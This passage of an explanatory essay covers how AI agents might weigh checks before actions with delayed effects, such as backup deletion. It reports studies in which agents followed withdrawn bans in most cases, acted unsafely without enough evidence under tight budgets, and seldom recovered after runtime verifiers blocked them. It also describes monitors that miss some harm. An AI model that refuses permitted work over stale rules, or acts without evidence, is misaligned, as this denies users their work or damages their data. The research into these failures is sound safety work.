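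A useful copy has to include the data, the programs that react to the change and some realistic input for them, and its clock has to move forward far enough for the delayed effect to occur. A company can do this with its own monthly job, but it can't ordinarily move Amazon's clock forward by 30 days to see which files S3 deletes, so it has to simulate the expiry rules or wait.

Researchers already use copies of an environment to teach agents when to act. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a program saves a checkpoint and tries each permitted action from it, such as using a tool, asking the user or handing the case to a person. It records whether the task succeeds, how much interaction it takes and whether a critical error occurs. A controller learns from these records to predict the results of each option and choose the best one. To cover delayed effects, the copies would have to keep running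 long after the agent had finished, so that an expired file or a failed monthly job could count as an error.

### Which checks are worth their cost

An agent can't run every possible query before every command. The standard answer from decision theory is to compare what a check costs with how much it improves the decision. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) proves that a query is better than acting at once exactly when:

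expected loss now − expected loss after hearing the answer > cost of the query

Both losses assume that the agent makes the best choice it can with the information it has. A query that can't change the choice therefore has no value. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the same rule to questions for a human user. The agent stops asking once no question is worth more than the trouble of answering it.

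Wang and colleagues show that the right decision can change twice as the stakes rise. Take the backup again, with these invented figures:

- There is a 2% chance that the bucket has a harmful expiry rule.
- Declining the upload costs $200, because somebody has to find another bucket.
- A check costs $1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. It might consist of reading the company's own notes about the bucket.

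Let *V* be the loss in dollars if the backup disappears. Uploading without a check has an expected cost of 0.02*V*. If the agent checks first and uploads only after an all-clear, the check wrongly clears a harmful bucket in 0.2% of cases (2% × 10%). It gives a warning in 11.6% of cases, most of them false alarms. The expected cost is:

1 + 0.002*V* + (0.116 × 200) = 24.2 + 0.002*V*

Comparing this with the other two options gives three ranges:

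| Loss if the backup disappears | Cheapest choice |
| --- | --- |
| Up to about $1,340 | Upload without checking |
| About $1,340 to $87,900 | Check, and upload only after an all-clear |
| More than $87,900 | Decline without checking |

For the most valuable backups, an unreliable check isn't worth running, because the upload would still be too risky even if the check found no problem. If the agent instead queries S3 for the expiry date of another file under the same rule, and the answer is always right, checking costs an average of $5 regardless of the backup's value. Checking is then the best choice for any backup worth more than $250.

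Wang and colleagues built a gate on this principle and tested it on 640 cases, each repeated three times. It spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action by the study's main measure. But the gate allowed only 44% of the proposed actions. Running every available check before deciding led to a harmful rate of 24%, probably because some facts had only an unreliable check or none.

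The harm a mistake would do can also be a better guide to where to spend effort than the difficulty of the task. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed number of attempts among 127 tasks. The total loss was 102 points when the hardest tasks got more attempts, 92 when tasks were chosen at random, and 83 when the attempts went to the tasks where mistakes were expected to do the most harm. The experiment tested repeated attempts, not checks before an action, but the same reasoning suggests that a one-line change to a backup rule may deserve more checking than a complicated change to a test server.

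Agents tend to use their checks badly when they have only a few. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six remembered facts and let them look up the source records of two. One fact was a prohibition, such as a ban on repeating a discount that had lost customers. A newer record had withdrawn the ban, and agents would have learned this by looking up the ban's source. In the main run, six models followed the outdated ban in 77% of cases, mostly because they had used their two checks on other facts.

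The researcher then replaced one of the two checks with the record that mattered. Correct decisions rose from 34 of 150 to 145 of 150 at the same budget. A real agent wouldn't know which record to choose, but in a related set-up, a single sentence telling agents to prefer memories that state a limit on a possible action raised correct decisions by 89 percentage points. All the outdated facts in these tests were bans, so the agents erred by being too cautious. An outdated permission would be more dangerous, and agents may treat it differently.

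An agent allowed too few checks may act anyway. In *Safe Under Budget?*, agents based on a small model completed tasks on test websites without seeing all the evidence they needed. This was clearest when the budget let them act and inspect some, but not all, of the evidence. A gate that required the missing evidence reduced unsafe actions but left more tasks undone.

An agent may not find a safe alternative after a check blocks its action. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that runtime checks stopped up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. After a block, they recovered at most 21% of the time. The checks also made conversations longer and used more computing power.

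These methods have a more basic weakness with delayed effects, because the agent has to estimate how likely the damage is and how severe it would be. In practice, it assigns a probability of zero to any effect it hasn't thought of, and then no check looks worthwhile. Google's operators didn't know that a blank parameter meant deletion after a year, so a careful calculation would have given them no reason to look it up. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) also notes that its rule for distributing checks ignores how today's actions affect later ones, and that delayed consequences would need a different model.

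A few fixed habits, such as reading back every new object and looking for references before deleting one, may therefore work better than calculating the value of each check. Nakayashiki's one-sentence rule is some evidence that such habits can direct an agent's attention even when nobody knows beforehand where the danger is.

### Limiting damage that nobody could foresee

When nobody can know about an effect before acting, engineers can still make the damage smaller or easier to undo. One way is soft deletion, which keeps deleted data for a while. Railway now keeps it for 48 hours, and Grigorev keeps old versions of backup files for the same reason. This works only if somebody notices the loss in time, and a week is too short for a file that people open once a year. A staged rollout applies a change to a few machines first. It catches effects that appear before the next stage, but Google's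 May release passed every stage because the policy that triggered the crash came later. Monitoring can catch slower effects if it has something to compare the system with. For example, to notice a missing file next month, a company has to keep a list of its files from before the change. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), a checker that looked only at a system's final state couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. Raising an alarm when either the final state or the record of the agent's actions showed harm caught 86% of the damage, compared with 60% and 78% for the two methods on their own.
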